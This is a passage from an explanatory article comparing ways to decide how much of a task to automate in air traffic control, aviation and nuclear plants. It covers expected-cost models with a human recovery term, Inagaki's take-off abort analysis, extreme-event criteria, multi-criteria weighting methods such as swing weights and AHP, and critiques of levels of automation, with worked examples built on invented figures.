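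Inagaki and Sheridan did not attach costs to these outcomes. Doing so gives a condition for preferring the brakes:

$$u\,a\,(1-h)\,M > s\,b\,(F_{\text{brake}} - F_{\text{warn}})$$

Here $u$ is the chance that the situation is dangerous and the driver is not braking, $a$ is the chance that the computer detects the danger, and $h$ is the chance that the driver responds to a warning in time. $s$ is the chance that the situation is safe and the driver is not braking, and $b$ is the chance that the computer wrongly detects danger in that case. If drivers respond to half of all warnings rather than nine in ten, automatic braking has five times as much left to prevent.

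Timing also affects the comparison. A computer that collects more evidence before acting makes fewer false judgments, but a late warning leaves the driver less time to respond. Automatic brakes need no time for a human reaction, so a designer can set them to activate later. The more automated version may therefore produce fewer false activations than the warning.

### Adding the chance of recovery

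A detection criterion covers only whether somebody notices a failure. Much of the worry about automation concerns what the operator can do afterwards, so a comparison between degrees of automation needs another term. As an illustration, which goes beyond Sheridan and Parasuraman's criterion, let the cost of an hour's operation be

$$\text{expected cost} = C + q\,(1-r)\,L.$$

$C$ is the routine cost when everything works, $q$ is the chance that the automation fails during the hour, $r$ is the chance that the human recovers from the failure, and $L$ is the average loss when the human does not recover.

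This example compares two versions of the conflict tool, using invented figures. The level 4 version suggests a resolution and has a routine cost of 1.0 per hour. The level 6 version acts unless the controller objects and has a routine cost of 0.6 per hour. Each fails once in 10,000 hours. Controllers recover from 90 percent of failures at level 4, where they still make every decision, and from 50 percent at level 6.

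$$\text{level 4: } 1.0 + 0.00001\,L \qquad\qquad \text{level 6: } 0.6 + 0.00005\,L$$

The two are equal when $L = 10{,}000$. Below that level 6 is cheaper, and above it level 4 is.

If the routine cost of an hour at level 4 is $500, the break-even loss is $5 million. A collision between two airliners costs far more than this, but $L$ is an average over all the failures that controllers don't recover from, and most of those would end with two aircraft passing uncomfortably close. If one in 100 ended in a collision costing $1 billion, $L$ would be at least $10 million and level 4 would be right. If one in 1,000 did and the rest cost nothing, $L$ would be $1 million and level 6 would be right. The choice therefore depends on the fraction that end in collision, which we may not know well enough to rely on.

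The formula also gives a dollar value for the operator's ability to recover. Each increase of 0.1 in $r$ is worth $0.1 \times qL$ an hour. At the break-even point, that is a tenth of the routine cost at level 4, or $50 an hour. Simulator practice that raised recovery at level 6 from 50 to 60 percent would be worth buying if it cost less than that.

As Bainbridge argued, more reliable automation can make the human part of the system worse, and we can calculate when this cancels the benefit. Suppose engineers halve the failure rate of the level 4 tool, but controllers become less practised and recover from 80 percent of failures instead of 90. Unrecovered failures are then exactly as common as before. At level 6, controllers already fail to recover half the time, so they would have to lose the ability to recover entirely to cancel the same improvement. Loss of practice therefore cancels reliability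 gains most easily where operators are still good at recovering from failures.

### Counting awareness once

In this calculation, situation awareness, complacency and skill loss matter because they change $r$. Workload also affects $r$, and it affects $C$ if overloaded controllers make more mistakes on an ordinary day.

A designer who has estimated $r$ properly should therefore not give these effects a further weight, because $r$ already accounts for them. Suppose the designer calculates the expected cost of the level 6 tool and then adds a penalty of 0.2 an hour because the tool reduces situation awareness. The break-even loss falls from 10,000 to 5,000. For any loss between those figures, the designer would now choose level 4 even though level 6 has the lower expected cost.

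On the second view, the primary criteria in the 2000 model become inputs to the estimate of harm. The designer needs them because reliability alone is a poor guide to how often failures lead to accidents. The advocates of limits were right that any estimate depends on whether the controller can still catch errors. An advocate of expected cost would reply that the calculation should therefore use the recovery rate of controllers who work with the new tool, not of controllers who have always worked by hand.

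Designers tend to be optimistic about how well people will recover. That is a good reason to enter a lower $r$ rather than add the extra penalty as a precaution. Lowering $r$ has a larger effect when the possible loss is larger, as it should. A fixed penalty of 0.2 would be far too large for an office printer and far too small for a reactor.

Measuring awareness separately is easier to defend than weighting it separately. Failures are rare, so a designer will seldom see enough of them to measure recovery directly. But the designer can pause a simulation at any time and ask controllers where the aircraft are. Poor answers are evidence of a low $r$. The designer double counts only if they use that evidence to lower $r$ and then also subtract points for poor awareness.

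### When to abort a take-off

In some tasks the chance of recovery changes within seconds, so the best allocation changes too. If an engine fails while an aircraft is accelerating down the runway, the pilot must either stop or continue into the air. The choice depends on a speed called V1, which varies with the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather. Under the American definition quoted in BCA's *Rethinking V1* (2021), V1 is the highest speed at which the pilot can take the first action to stop and still stop within the distance allowed. It is also the lowest speed at which the pilot can continue after losing the most critical engine and still reach the required height in time. Pilots commonly call V1 the decision speed, which BCA considers misleading because a pilot who only starts to decide at V1 is already late.

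The rule to stop below V1 and continue above it is simple but hard to apply. According to Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, the pilot has one or two seconds to recognise the alert, work out what has happened, decide, and pull back the throttles. A burst tyre or a bird strike can look like an engine failure, and the alert may be false. Inagaki noted in the original analysis in 2000 that every year there were reports of aircraft overrunning the runway after an inappropriate decision to stop.

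Inagaki modelled the decision in terms of expected loss, given that an engine failure alert has just sounded. The model allows for a false alert, for a pilot who misreads the situation, and for a pilot who can't tell whether the alert is genuine and hesitates. Wrong and late decisions have costs that depend on the circumstances. A much simplified version, for an alert just before V1, conveys the idea. If a computer that trusts the alert stops the aircraft at once, it will sometimes stop for nothing. If the pilot decides, hesitation will sometimes make the stop too late. The computer is the better choice when

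$$h\,D > a\,W,$$

where $h$ is the chance that the pilot hesitates, $D$ the cost of a late decision, $a$ the chance that the alert is false, and $W$ the cost of stopping needlessly. At low speed a second's delay uses up a little spare runway, so $D$ is small and the pilot should decide. Close to V1 the same delay may put the aircraft off the end.

Inagaki's full analysis shows the same pattern. The pilot should have authority when the speed is far below V1. The computer should have it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot may hesitate. At speeds in between, the better choice depends on the situation. So neither full automation nor permanent human authority has the lowest expected loss throughout the take-off. This supports adaptive automation, in which the level of automation changes during use. It also conflicts with the principle that a human must always have the final say, which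 Inagaki had already criticised on similar grounds in *Situation-Adaptive Responsibility Allocation for Human-Centered Automation* (1995).

People who want to keep the pilot in charge can try to improve the display instead. An "Engine Failure" message means abort the takeoff before V1 but continue after it, so the pilot has to interpret it under time pressure. In an experiment reported in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999) found that a plain "Go" or "Abort" message worked better. But such advice quickly goes out of date, which they argued may affect pilots' trust in the automation and their confidence in themselves. Decisions were also less accurate with the new display than when authority could pass between the pilot and the computer.

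The result applies only to the events in the model. OPSGROUP's *Rejected take-offs aren’t new* cites a 2017 MD-83 accident in which stopping above V1 was the right decision because the elevator was jammed and the aircraft could not lift off. A computer designed around engine failures, with authority to enforce the usual rule of continuing above V1, would have kept the aircraft accelerating towards the end of the runway. To include such cases, the designer has to estimate how often events the computer cannot recognise will occur, and add the resulting loss to the cost of giving it authority.

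### What a single sum can leave out

An expected cost can account for fatigue if the designer lets $r$ vary over the shift. Suppose a controller recovers from 95 percent of failures during the first six hours and 75 percent during the last two. The average is 90 percent, but using it understates the harm if the heaviest traffic comes at the end, when a failure also does the most damage. Inagaki notes more generally that giving a task to whoever does it better may not remain the best choice all day, because people tire. Letting the operator switch on the automation when needed may not help. In a laboratory study by Harris, Hancock and Arthur that Inagaki describes, tired participants were less likely to turn on the automation even when they were supposed to use it.

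Job quality is harder to include in an expected cost, because it matters to operators even if it never causes an error. In Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace*, Pritchett says that much current autonomy leaves the supervisor to "sit there and wait for something to happen" and then intervene fast enough. People do this job badly, which lowers $r$, but it would be dull even if they did it well. Inagaki warns that when designers assign each task to the human or the machine, whichever is cheaper, operators may get no satisfaction from the tasks left to them, or may not even know which tasks are theirs.

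An advocate of expected cost can add a term for boredom, such as the extra pay people would demand to take the duller job. This is a reasonable start, but the figure partly reflects how badly they need the work. Controllers in a town with no other employer would demand less, so the same boredom would count for less in the design.

Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki, whose work Inagaki summarises, simulated an emergency in a nuclear plant in which a coolant valve has to be closed after a steam generator tube ruptures. They compared level 5 (the operator approves), level 6 (the operator can veto) and level 7 (the computer acts and then reports). Level 6 had the shortest expected time to finish the sequence, but level 7 was best for mental workload, so choosing between them means weighing time against workload. If workload matters only because overloaded operators make mistakes, the designer can convert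 it into expected delays and errors and add these to the other consequences. But if sparing the operator is worth something in itself, somebody also has to decide how much extra time to accept for it.

People may also dislike losing control of an action even when it makes them safer. Inagaki and Sheridan report a simulator study by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai in which drivers accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake. The drivers did not fully accept a system that blocked the steering when they tried to change lanes into the path of a faster car, although it prevented more accidents than a warning did. The computer never misjudged the situation, so false activations cannot explain this. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they failed to do more readily than one that stops them doing what they want. They also discuss a system that stiffens the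 steering wheel but lets a determined driver push through. Even if it worked perfectly, it would prevent fewer accidents than the stricter system, but it could be the better design if drivers switched the stricter one off.

### Averages and catastrophes

Expected cost treats a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 million the same as a certain loss of $1. Haimes (1992), in *Risk of Extreme Events and the Fallacy of the Expected Value*, objected that this hides the events that matter most. He argued that managers care about the risk in the case in front of them, not the average result over all similar cases.

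*Water System Complexity and the Misuse of Modeling and Optimization* (Haimes) illustrates the objection with two possible groundwater contamination events. One has a probability of 0.1 and contaminates the water at 2 parts per billion, and the other has a probability of 0.00001 and contaminates it at 20,000 parts per billion. Each adds 0.2 parts per billion to the expected contamination, yet no sensible water manager would treat them as equivalent.

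The example is persuasive, but part of the problem is that it averages contamination rather than harm. If 2 parts per billion hurts nobody and 20,000 poisons a town, almost all the expected harm comes from the rare event. An analyst who put a proper cost on each outcome before averaging would see this. Similarly, if a collision closes an airline or makes a country shut down its air traffic system for weeks, those losses belong in $L$, and omitting them would be a mistake in the inputs.

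Economists can go further and replace money with utility, a measure of how good or bad an outcome is for the person deciding, so that losing $10 million can count as more than ten times as bad as losing $1 million. This still leaves open whether a disaster is worse than the same harm spread over many small accidents. Suppose a regulator thinks it is and raises the number of deaths in each accident to the power of 1.2. A crash that kills 200 people then counts as much as about 577 deaths in separate accidents. The regulator would prefer a design that avoided the crash even if it caused 300 people to die one at a time, and that choice would be hard to justify to the families of the 300.

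An average also predicts actual results better when it covers more cases. According to *Risk analysis and management. Basic concepts and principles*, an expected value can be a good guide to the actual result when that result is the sum of many separate projects. A national air traffic system with a million sector-hours a year would average about 10 unrecovered failures annually with the level 4 tool above and about 50 with the level 6 tool, and the actual counts would be close to those averages. But a company with one plant and a tiny yearly risk of destroying it will either lose nothing or be ruined. The company could still base its decision on an average cost, but that average does not forecast either outcome.

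Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss decision criteria other than expected value. The table applies several that are common in decision theory to the two conflict tools. It uses the break-even loss of 10,000, at which the tools' expected costs are equal.

| Basis for the decision | Level 4 | Level 6 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost per hour | 1.1 | 1.1 | Either |
| Average cost of the worst hour in 10,000 | 1,001 | 5,000.6 | Level 4 |
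| Cost of the worst possible hour | 10,001 | 10,000.6 | Level 6 |
| Greatest regret | 0.4 | 9,999.6 | Level 4 |

Minimising the worst possible cost takes no account of probability. Both tools can end in the same disaster, so only the routine cost separates them, and the rule leads to the tool with five times as many unrecovered failures, even though it sounds like the most cautious rule. Another rule is to minimise the greatest regret, which is the extra cost of having chosen one design when the other would have done better in the same circumstances. The figures assume that a controller who can recover from a failure at level 6 could also have recovered from it at level 4, so this rule leads to level 4. But it would do so even if the tool failed once in a trillion hours, so a designer who followed it could hardly automate anything that might one day do serious harm.

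The average over the worst outcomes avoids both absurdities. Frohwein, Haimes and Lambert (2000), in *Risk of Extreme Events in Multiobjective Decision Trees Part 2. Rare Events*, define it as the expected result within a chosen share of the worst cases. In the table, it distinguishes two tools with the same ordinary average, because half of the worst 1 in 10,000 hours involve a loss at level 6 and only a tenth do at level 4. The share is difficult to choose, however. If it is the worst 1 in 100,000 hours, every hour in it involves a loss under both tools, and level 6 again comes out slightly ahead because its routine cost is lower. Geiger (2024), in *Catastrophic risk*, abandons expected utility for rare extreme events, so specialists still disagree about how to treat them.

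Haimes would report the average over extreme events alongside the ordinary average, and have decision makers trade the cost of prevention against each. For the conflict tools, they would see that the two designs cost the same on average but that level 6 has nearly five times the cost in its worst hours. They would then have to decide how much that difference matters to them. If they compared only expected costs, they would treat the two designs as equal without making that judgment.

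## Third view: keep the criteria separate and state the weights

An airline, a controllers' union and a safety regulator could accept every figure about two conflict tools and still disagree about which one to buy, because they weigh the figures differently. A single expected cost makes that disagreement easy to miss. Multi-criteria decision analysis is a family of methods for comparing options on several criteria without first converting them all into money. Analysts score each design on each criterion, and the decision-maker has to state how much each criterion counts.

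The first reason to keep the criteria separate is that some effects have no agreed price. Fuel and technicians' time have market prices, but a controller's situation awareness does not. An analyst can still put a dollar figure on it, but readers who see that figure beside the fuel bill may take it for the same kind of fact. A weight of 0.25 is plainly somebody's opinion, and a union that thinks it too low can replace it with 0.40 and see whether the decision changes. If the decision stays the same, nobody needs to settle the disagreement about the weight.

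An advocate of expected cost could reply that weights are effectively prices, and this is nearly right. If money is one of the criteria, the weights imply a dollar value for each of the others. The larger difference is that the third view takes its numbers from the stated preferences of the people deciding, while the second takes them from wages, accident costs and other outside evidence.

### Scores and swing weights

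The analyst first lists the options and removes any that another option beats on every criterion. Suppose that two suppliers offer a conflict tool that acts unless the controller objects. With the first tool, a sector can handle 42 aircraft and controllers take 30 seconds to recover from a failure; with the second, the figures are 40 aircraft and 33 seconds. If the second tool also saves less work and takes longer to install, the analyst can remove it. This step doesn't require weights, so people can do it together even when they agree on little else.

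Suppose three tools are left. The first only gives advice (level 4), the second acts unless vetoed (level 6), and the third is fully automatic (level 10). All the figures are invented, and the scores are in brackets.

| Criterion | Advice only | Act unless vetoed | Fully automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance (aircraft handled) | 35 (0) | 42 (70) | 45 (100) |
| Workload relief (seconds of work per minute) | 36 (0) | 24 (60) | 16 (100) |
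| Failure recovery (seconds to recover) | 20 (100) | 30 (60) | 45 (0) |
| Ease of integration (months to install) | 6 (100) | 18 (40) | 26 (0) |

On each criterion the best tool scores 100 and the worst scores 0. The one in between gets a score in proportion:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{level} - \text{worst}}{\text{best} - \text{worst}}, \qquad \text{for example } 100 \times \frac{42-35}{45-35} = 70.$$

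Scoring in proportion is a simplification. Cutting a controller's work from 36 seconds a minute to 24 may be a great relief, while a further cut to 16 may only add boredom. In that case 24 seconds should score close to 100, and perhaps higher than 16 seconds does.

A swing weight reflects the value of moving one criterion from its worst to its best level among the options compared. To find a regulator's swing weights, the analyst describes an imaginary tool that matches the worst of the three tools on every criterion: 35 aircraft, 36 seconds of work a minute, 45 seconds to recover and 26 months to install. The analyst then asks which of these the regulator would improve first. Suppose the regulator chooses recovery, from 45 seconds to 20. That swing gets 100 points. The regulator judges the other swings against it, and gives 40 points to handling ten more aircraft, 30 to the reduction in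 work and 30 to the faster installation. Dividing each score by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.50 for recovery, 0.20 for routine performance, and 0.15 each for workload and integration.

Each tool's total is then the sum of its scores multiplied by the weights:

$$V = \sum_i w_i\,s_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

### One set of scores, three winners

The next table gives weights for routine performance, workload relief, failure recovery and integration, in that order. The first row might suit someone with no strong leaning, the second row has the regulator's weights, and the third row might suit an airline with crowded routes.

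| Weights | Advice only | Act unless vetoed | Fully automatic | Seconds of recovery worth giving up for one more aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 / 0.25 / 0.25 / 0.15 | 40 | **60.5** | 60 | 3.5 |
| 0.20 / 0.15 / 0.50 / 0.15 | **65** | 59 | 35 | 1 |
| 0.45 / 0.30 / 0.15 / 0.10 | 25 | 62.5 | **75** | 7.5 |

Each tool wins under one set of weights, although nobody disputes the scores. The last column converts each set of weights into an exchange rate between aircraft and seconds of recovery time. In the first row, a weight of 0.35 is spread over a range of ten aircraft and a weight of 0.25 over a range of 25 seconds, so one aircraft is worth 0.035 and one second 0.01. The tool that acts unless vetoed lets the sector handle seven more aircraft than the advice-only tool, an increase of a fifth, but makes recovery ten seconds slower. On these two criteria alone, someone using the first set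 of weights would accept up to 24.5 seconds for the seven aircraft, while the regulator would accept only seven seconds and would therefore refuse. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens left open in 2000 how to weigh such criteria, and swing weights at least produce an answer that other people can inspect.

The analyst should then vary the weights. In the first row, moving just 0.01 of weight from failure recovery to routine performance puts the fully automatic tool ahead of the tool that acts unless vetoed, by 61 to 60.6. If weight moves the other way and the weights for workload and integration stay the same, the tool that acts unless vetoed stays ahead until the weight for recovery reaches about 0.44. So people who broadly accept the first row only have to agree on whether the weight for recovery lies between about 0.24 and 0.44.

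Swing weights take more effort than asking people how important each criterion is, but an importance weight means very little without a range. Suppose a committee assigns importance weights of 0.40 to recovery, 0.25 to workload, 0.20 to routine performance and 0.15 to integration. With the scores above, the totals are 55 for advice only, 59 for acting unless vetoed and 45 for full automation. Engineers then improve the fully automatic tool so that controllers recover in 30 seconds instead of 45. The worst recovery time on the list is now 30 seconds, so two of the tools score 0 for recovery. The totals become 55, 35 and 45, which puts the advice-only tool first even though only the fully automatic tool has changed.

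The mistake was to keep the weight at 0.40 after the range it covers had shrunk from 25 seconds to 10. If the committee had kept valuing each second as before, the fully automatic tool would have gained 24 points and won with 69. The statement "safety is twice as important as capacity" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies how much safety and how much capacity.

### Comparing criteria in pairs

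The analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty proposed in the 1970s, is a popular alternative. People compare two criteria at a time and state how many times more important one is than the other, usually on a scale from 1 to 9. They then compare the options in pairs on each criterion. The answers for the criteria go into a matrix $A$, and the weights $w$ are the solution to

$$A\,w = \lambda_{\max}\,w,$$

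where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. If the answers agree perfectly with each other, $\lambda_{\max}$ equals the number of criteria. The further it rises above that number, the more the answers conflict. A consistency ratio compares the conflict with what random answers would produce, and by convention 0.1 is the most that users should accept.

Donmez and Cummings (2010), in *Metric Selection for Evaluating Human Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, tested the method on 31 human factors practitioners. Participants had to choose between performance on a second task, a questionnaire and pupil width as the measure of workload in a planned experiment on supervising drones. Each participant made a first choice, then worked through the problem twice, once with pairwise comparisons and once by dragging the criteria into ten slots from low to high importance. The pairwise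 method took about seven minutes longer.

The consistency check caused much of the trouble. If someone rated A and B as both moderately more important than C, and A as slightly more important than B, the ratio came to 0.19 and the software asked them to try again. Participants were asked to retry nearly half the times a check applied, and one retried 14 times. Some said they had stopped thinking about the criteria and were adjusting their answers to get the ratio below 0.1. Others liked the check, and a few said the method made them think harder.

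Both methods usually agreed with participants' first choice. Among the participants who had to pick one measure, the pairwise result matched that choice 73 percent of the time and the slots result matched it 87 percent of the time. Donmez and Cummings thought it more likely that participants had steered each method towards the answer they expected than that the methods worked, although experts presumably choose well. A manager who already had a favourite conflict tool could do the same. An analyst can make steering harder by showing people the ranges when they set the weights, but not where each tool falls within them.

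Donmez and Cummings also mention criticism of how the process combines individual weights. A well-known problem of this kind is rank reversal, in which adding an option changes the order of the existing ones. It arises because the standard version gives each option a share of every criterion, and the shares must add up to one.

Suppose that only routine performance and failure recovery matter, and that they have equal weights. A judge compares a tool that acts unless vetoed with one that only gives advice. The judge rates the first tool three times as good for routine performance and the second four times as good for recovery. The advice-only tool then gets a quarter of the score for routine performance and four-fifths of the score for recovery.

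$$\text{advice only: } \frac{0.25+0.80}{2} = 0.525 \qquad \text{act unless vetoed: } \frac{0.75+0.20}{2} = 0.475$$

Now another supplier offers an identical advice-only tool. The shares become 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for routine performance, and 0.444, 0.111 and 0.444 for recovery.

$$\text{each advice-only tool: } \frac{0.2+0.444}{2} = 0.322 \qquad \text{act unless vetoed: } \frac{0.6+0.111}{2} = 0.356$$

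The tool that acts unless vetoed now wins, although the judge's opinions of the first two tools have not changed, because the two advice-only tools split the large share for recovery, much as two similar candidates can split a vote. A later version of the process divides each option's rating by the best rating instead of by the sum. This prevents a duplicate from changing the order, though a new option that is the best on some criterion can still change it. Adding a tool can also change the order with swing weights, but the analyst can avoid this by keeping the original scale, even if the new tool scores 120 or −10.

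### A published set of weights

Researchers have used pairwise comparison to divide work between people and machines in drone control stations, spacecraft cockpits and weapons control. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Man-machine function allocation based on fuzzy analytic hierarchy process*, used a variant that accepts vague judgments instead of exact ratios. But researchers rarely report the weights alongside the level of automation they led to.

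Liu, Zuo and Zhang (2011), in *Human-Machine Function Allocation In Information Systems*, did publish both. They studied how far a computer system at Beijing's science and technology committee should automate the choice of reviewers for research projects. Three experts who used the system compared manual and automatic selection. The first expert's weights and judgments were as follows, with the three parts of effectiveness combined.

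| Criterion | Weight | Share for the human | Share for the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness (mainly completing the task correctly) | 0.614 | 0.757 | 0.243 |
| Efficiency (time taken) | 0.203 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| User satisfaction | 0.117 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| Cost | 0.065 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| **Weighted total** | | **0.537** | **0.463** |

The human totals for the other two experts were 0.710 and 0.508. Combined across all three experts, the totals were 0.588 for the human and 0.411 for the machine. Liu and colleagues plotted this result on a chart of human performance against machine performance, divided into regions for different levels of automation. The point fell in a middle region, where the user enters restrictions such as the reviewer's age and field, the computer proposes a list, and the user adjusts it and makes the final decision. The team then tested a prototype with users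 and adjusted the design in response.

This is a sensible design, but the weights only weakly support it. If the first expert's weight for effectiveness dropped below about 0.55, with the others rising in proportion, the machine would score higher. The experts judged which criterion was more important without being given ranges, so the low weight for cost could mean they cared little about money or expected the costs to be similar.

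A more serious problem is that the chart cannot identify tasks that both people and machines do badly. Harold Price designed the original in the 1980s to show that some tasks suit both and others suit neither, and he wanted designers to avoid the second kind altogether. In Liu and colleagues' version, the two totals always add up to one, apart from rounding, so a task that both do superbly would land on the same spot as one that both do terribly.

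More recent work often compares levels of automation without weighting criteria. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) concerns physical systems that people and computers control together. It treats each level as a separate design, defined by the actions the automation may take. An algorithm then checks whether the automation can meet its objectives safely, given how the human behaves. The result is a pass or a fail, so this method is closer to the first view.

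The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has been reviewing methods of this kind because new reactors will probably be more automated than existing ones. In *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025) screened 8,729 publications and kept 123 on how to divide work between people and machines, leaving out research on driving. About 39 percent of these were purely qualitative, 24 percent quantitative and 27 percent a mix of the two. The researchers found no meaningful difference in age between the quantitative methods and the others. A quantitative method needn't involve anyone's stated preferences. In one example, an algorithm estimates how demanding each step of an assembly job is and divides the steps between a worker and a robot. If the worker slows down or makes too many errors, the robot takes on more steps.

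### Measures without a total

Some researchers report each measure separately without assigning weights. Amy Pritchett and colleagues at Georgia Tech did this for the division of work between pilots and cockpit automation. They first set out five requirements for any acceptable division, without trying to find the best one. Each person or machine must be able to perform each of its tasks, and must also be able to handle all of them at once. The coordination required must be manageable, and the division must suit the way the work changes over time. Finally, designers should choose the division deliberately and early, before building technology that is expensive to change.

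*Measuring human-automation function allocation* (2014) presents measures of eight possible problems for comparing the remaining ways to divide work between people and automation: workload, an unstable work environment, mismatches between responsibility and authority, incoherent sets of tasks, interruptions by the automation, conditions beyond the automation's limits, obstacles to people adapting how they work, and poor mission performance. According to the paper, improving one may worsen another, so designers need to look at all eight together.

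In *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, the project's final report to NASA, Johnson applied the measures to an airliner descending towards Los Angeles. A computer model of a pilot flew the descent with four ways of dividing the work between pilot and computer. In the most automated, instructions from air traffic control went straight into the flight management computer. In the second, the pilot entered them. In the third, the computer managed the route over the ground and the pilot managed the descent. In the fourth, the pilot set the targets for both.

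The results did not rise or fall steadily with the amount of automation. The two highly automated arrangements each required about 540 actions per flight from the pilot, the mixed one about 900 and the mostly manual one about 770. The mixed arrangement needed the most because the pilot had to operate some of the automation and monitor the rest. The most automated and the mostly manual arrangements did not differ significantly in the number of actions or the time they took, but in the most automated one, monitoring had replaced much of the flying. The most automated arrangement scored as badly as the mixed one on coherence, which is highest when one party handles all of a related group of tasks. The mostly manual arrangement was the most predictable for the pilot.

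Which arrangements performed better depended on the circumstances. When air traffic control cleared the aircraft to descend too late, the two more manual arrangements broke fewer altitude and speed restrictions, because the pilot could command a steeper descent than the flight management computer allowed. With an unexpected tailwind, the two more automated ones did better, because the computer adjusted the flight path constantly and the pilot did so only at intervals. Johnson had assumed in the model that the pilot would not notice the computer's limit, so the first result partly followed from that assumption. Still, a designer who wanted a single performance score would have to decide how much late descents and tailwinds should each count. Part of that decision is a matter of fact rather than preference, because an airline can look up how often each occurs.

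Johnson also suggests that a computer on the aircraft could calculate the measures during flight and detect when another arrangement would score higher. The computer would not need weights if the other arrangement scored higher on all eight measures. Otherwise it would need weights to decide, and somebody would have to set them before take-off.

NASA also funded the Automation Design Advisor Tool, a program for designers of flight management systems. The designer recreates the displays and controls on screen and describes how pilots use them. The program then gives separate traffic-light ratings for six things: the layout, how noticeable changes are, how meaningful the terms are, how easily pilots could confuse terms and symbols, how complex the system's modes are, and the procedures for using the system. For each problem, it links to summaries of the relevant research.

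The rating for noticeable changes comes from a model of visual attention. It predicts whether pilots will notice a mode change based on how conspicuous the signal is, where it appears, whether they expect it, and how busy they are. Someone who hasn't noticed a change within five to ten seconds will probably miss it. When five people used the tool to rate three systems, a commercial system with known problems came last, a newer one came second, and one that human factors specialists had designed to fix such problems came first, as the developers had expected. The test was fairly easy because the three systems differed so much in quality.

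Six lights are more useful than one total to a designer who wants to know what to fix, because a red light for complexity identifies a particular problem. But a designer choosing between a system with a red light for complexity and one with a red light for layout will still weigh the two, without writing down the weights. Most of the ratings also concern how a system looks and how pilots operate it, rather than how much of the work it should do.

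### Overlap, and gains that pay for losses

Donmez, Pina and Cummings (2008), in *Evaluation Criteria for Human-Automation Performance Metrics*, warned that two closely correlated measures may be capturing the same thing. They were writing about experiments, where extra measures waste money and raise the chance of a false finding. When a designer combines such measures in a weighted sum, the risk is that the same thing gets counted twice.

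The three conflict tools may already have this problem. A sector can handle more aircraft partly because the automation relieves the controller of work. If people value the relief only for that reason, it should not have its own weight. If we remove it from the first set of weights and scale up the rest to add up to one, the totals become 53.3 for advice only, 60.7 for acting unless vetoed and 46.7 for full automation. The fully automatic tool drops from half a point behind the winner to last place. But if controllers value a less exhausting shift for its own sake, workload relief deserves a weight even though it is correlated with capacity. The analyst therefore has to ask people why they care about each criterion.

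Measurement can also go wrong before anyone combines the criteria. Donmez and colleagues describe a study in which participants rated their own situation awareness. About half based the rating on how much information they had attended to, and the other half on how much they thought they had missed. An analyst who averaged those ratings and converted them to a 0-to-100 score would be weighting a mixture of two different things.

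People who care most about safety tend to object to adding the scores together at all. Under the third set of weights, the fully automatic tool wins easily even though controllers take 45 seconds to recover from a failure, because high scores for capacity and workload make up for a zero on recovery. If two aircraft are 30 seconds from a collision, the extra capacity does not help the people on board. The FAA's 2003 rule against automation that reduces human involvement also covered reductions in situation awareness and in the person's own performance, so as written it ruled out this kind of trade-off.

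*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) avoids addition for a similar reason. It rates an AI system's degree of automation with three numbers between 0 and 1: how far the system decides for itself, how hard it is for people to override, and how slowly they would detect a failure. The overall figure is the highest of the three. Suppose a system needs human approval (0.5) and is easy to override (0.2), but its failures take weeks to detect (0.9). The average is 0.53, which looks moderate, but the maximum is 0.9. The paper uses the maximum because any one of the three can allow harm to go unchecked.

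A buyer could apply the same idea to the conflict tools by choosing the one whose worst score is highest. That would be the tool that acts unless vetoed, since its worst score is 40 and each of the others has a zero. If the buyer compares weighted totals instead, an all-rounder can win only if its scores are high enough. The two extreme tools' totals always add up to 100, so at least one of them gets 50 or more, and a compromise that scored 45 on everything would lose under any weights.

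But judging by the worst score works badly when the scores are relative. A zero only means a tool is the worst of the three on that criterion. The advice-only tool gets its zeros for handling 35 aircraft and for leaving the controller with 36 seconds of work a minute, and both might be acceptable. A tool could lose because of a trivial shortfall on one criterion, however good it was on the rest.

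Weights usually work better when combined with the limits of the first view. If the regulator rules out any tool with a recovery time above 35 seconds, the fully automatic tool is excluded, whatever its total. On the original scales, the tool that acts unless vetoed then wins under the first and third sets of weights, and the tool that only gives advice wins under the second. The regulator and the airline now disagree only about whether seven more aircraft, less work for the controller and a slower installation are worth ten more seconds of recovery time. If designers could cut those ten seconds, the tool that acts unless vetoed would win under all three sets of weights.

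## Fourth view: redesign the joint work instead of choosing a level

People who hold the fourth view would start with those ten seconds. Controllers may be slow to recover because they don't know which aircraft the conflict tool was turning, or why. A designer could show the tool's planned turns on the radar display, or let the controller drag a proposed path somewhere better while the tool checks that the new path is safe. With either change, the tool could stay at level 6 and controllers might still recover faster. The critics of levels think designers gain more by improving designs than by choosing among existing ones, which is what the other three views help them do.

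*Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types*, drawing on work by John Lee, distinguishes a "who does what" perspective from a "how to work together" perspective. A designer taking the first perspective divides a task such as driving into subtasks and assigns each to the person or the machine. The second perspective focuses more on what information each needs about the other and what happens when their decisions conflict.

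### The case against levels

In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published an article by David Kaber, who had helped develop one of the standard sets of levels, along with replies from other specialists. Jamieson and Skraaning wrote the most hostile of the replies described here, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, in which they argued that researchers should consider abandoning levels altogether.

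Their first complaint is that level-based models don't give designers reliable predictions. A designer who uses one expects to pick a level and read off its likely effects on performance, workload and awareness. That requires data on how people perform in conditions like those of the new design. Harold Price, whose chart Liu and colleagues later adapted, wrote in 1985 that such data "do not now exist, and they probably never will". Jamieson and Skraaning thought this was still true. In twenty years of realistic simulator studies, they had found human factors models of little use for predicting operators' performance, and they saw little support for level-based predictions in the few earlier experiments with professional operators. They accepted that the models might work for simple tasks that a student can learn in a few hours.

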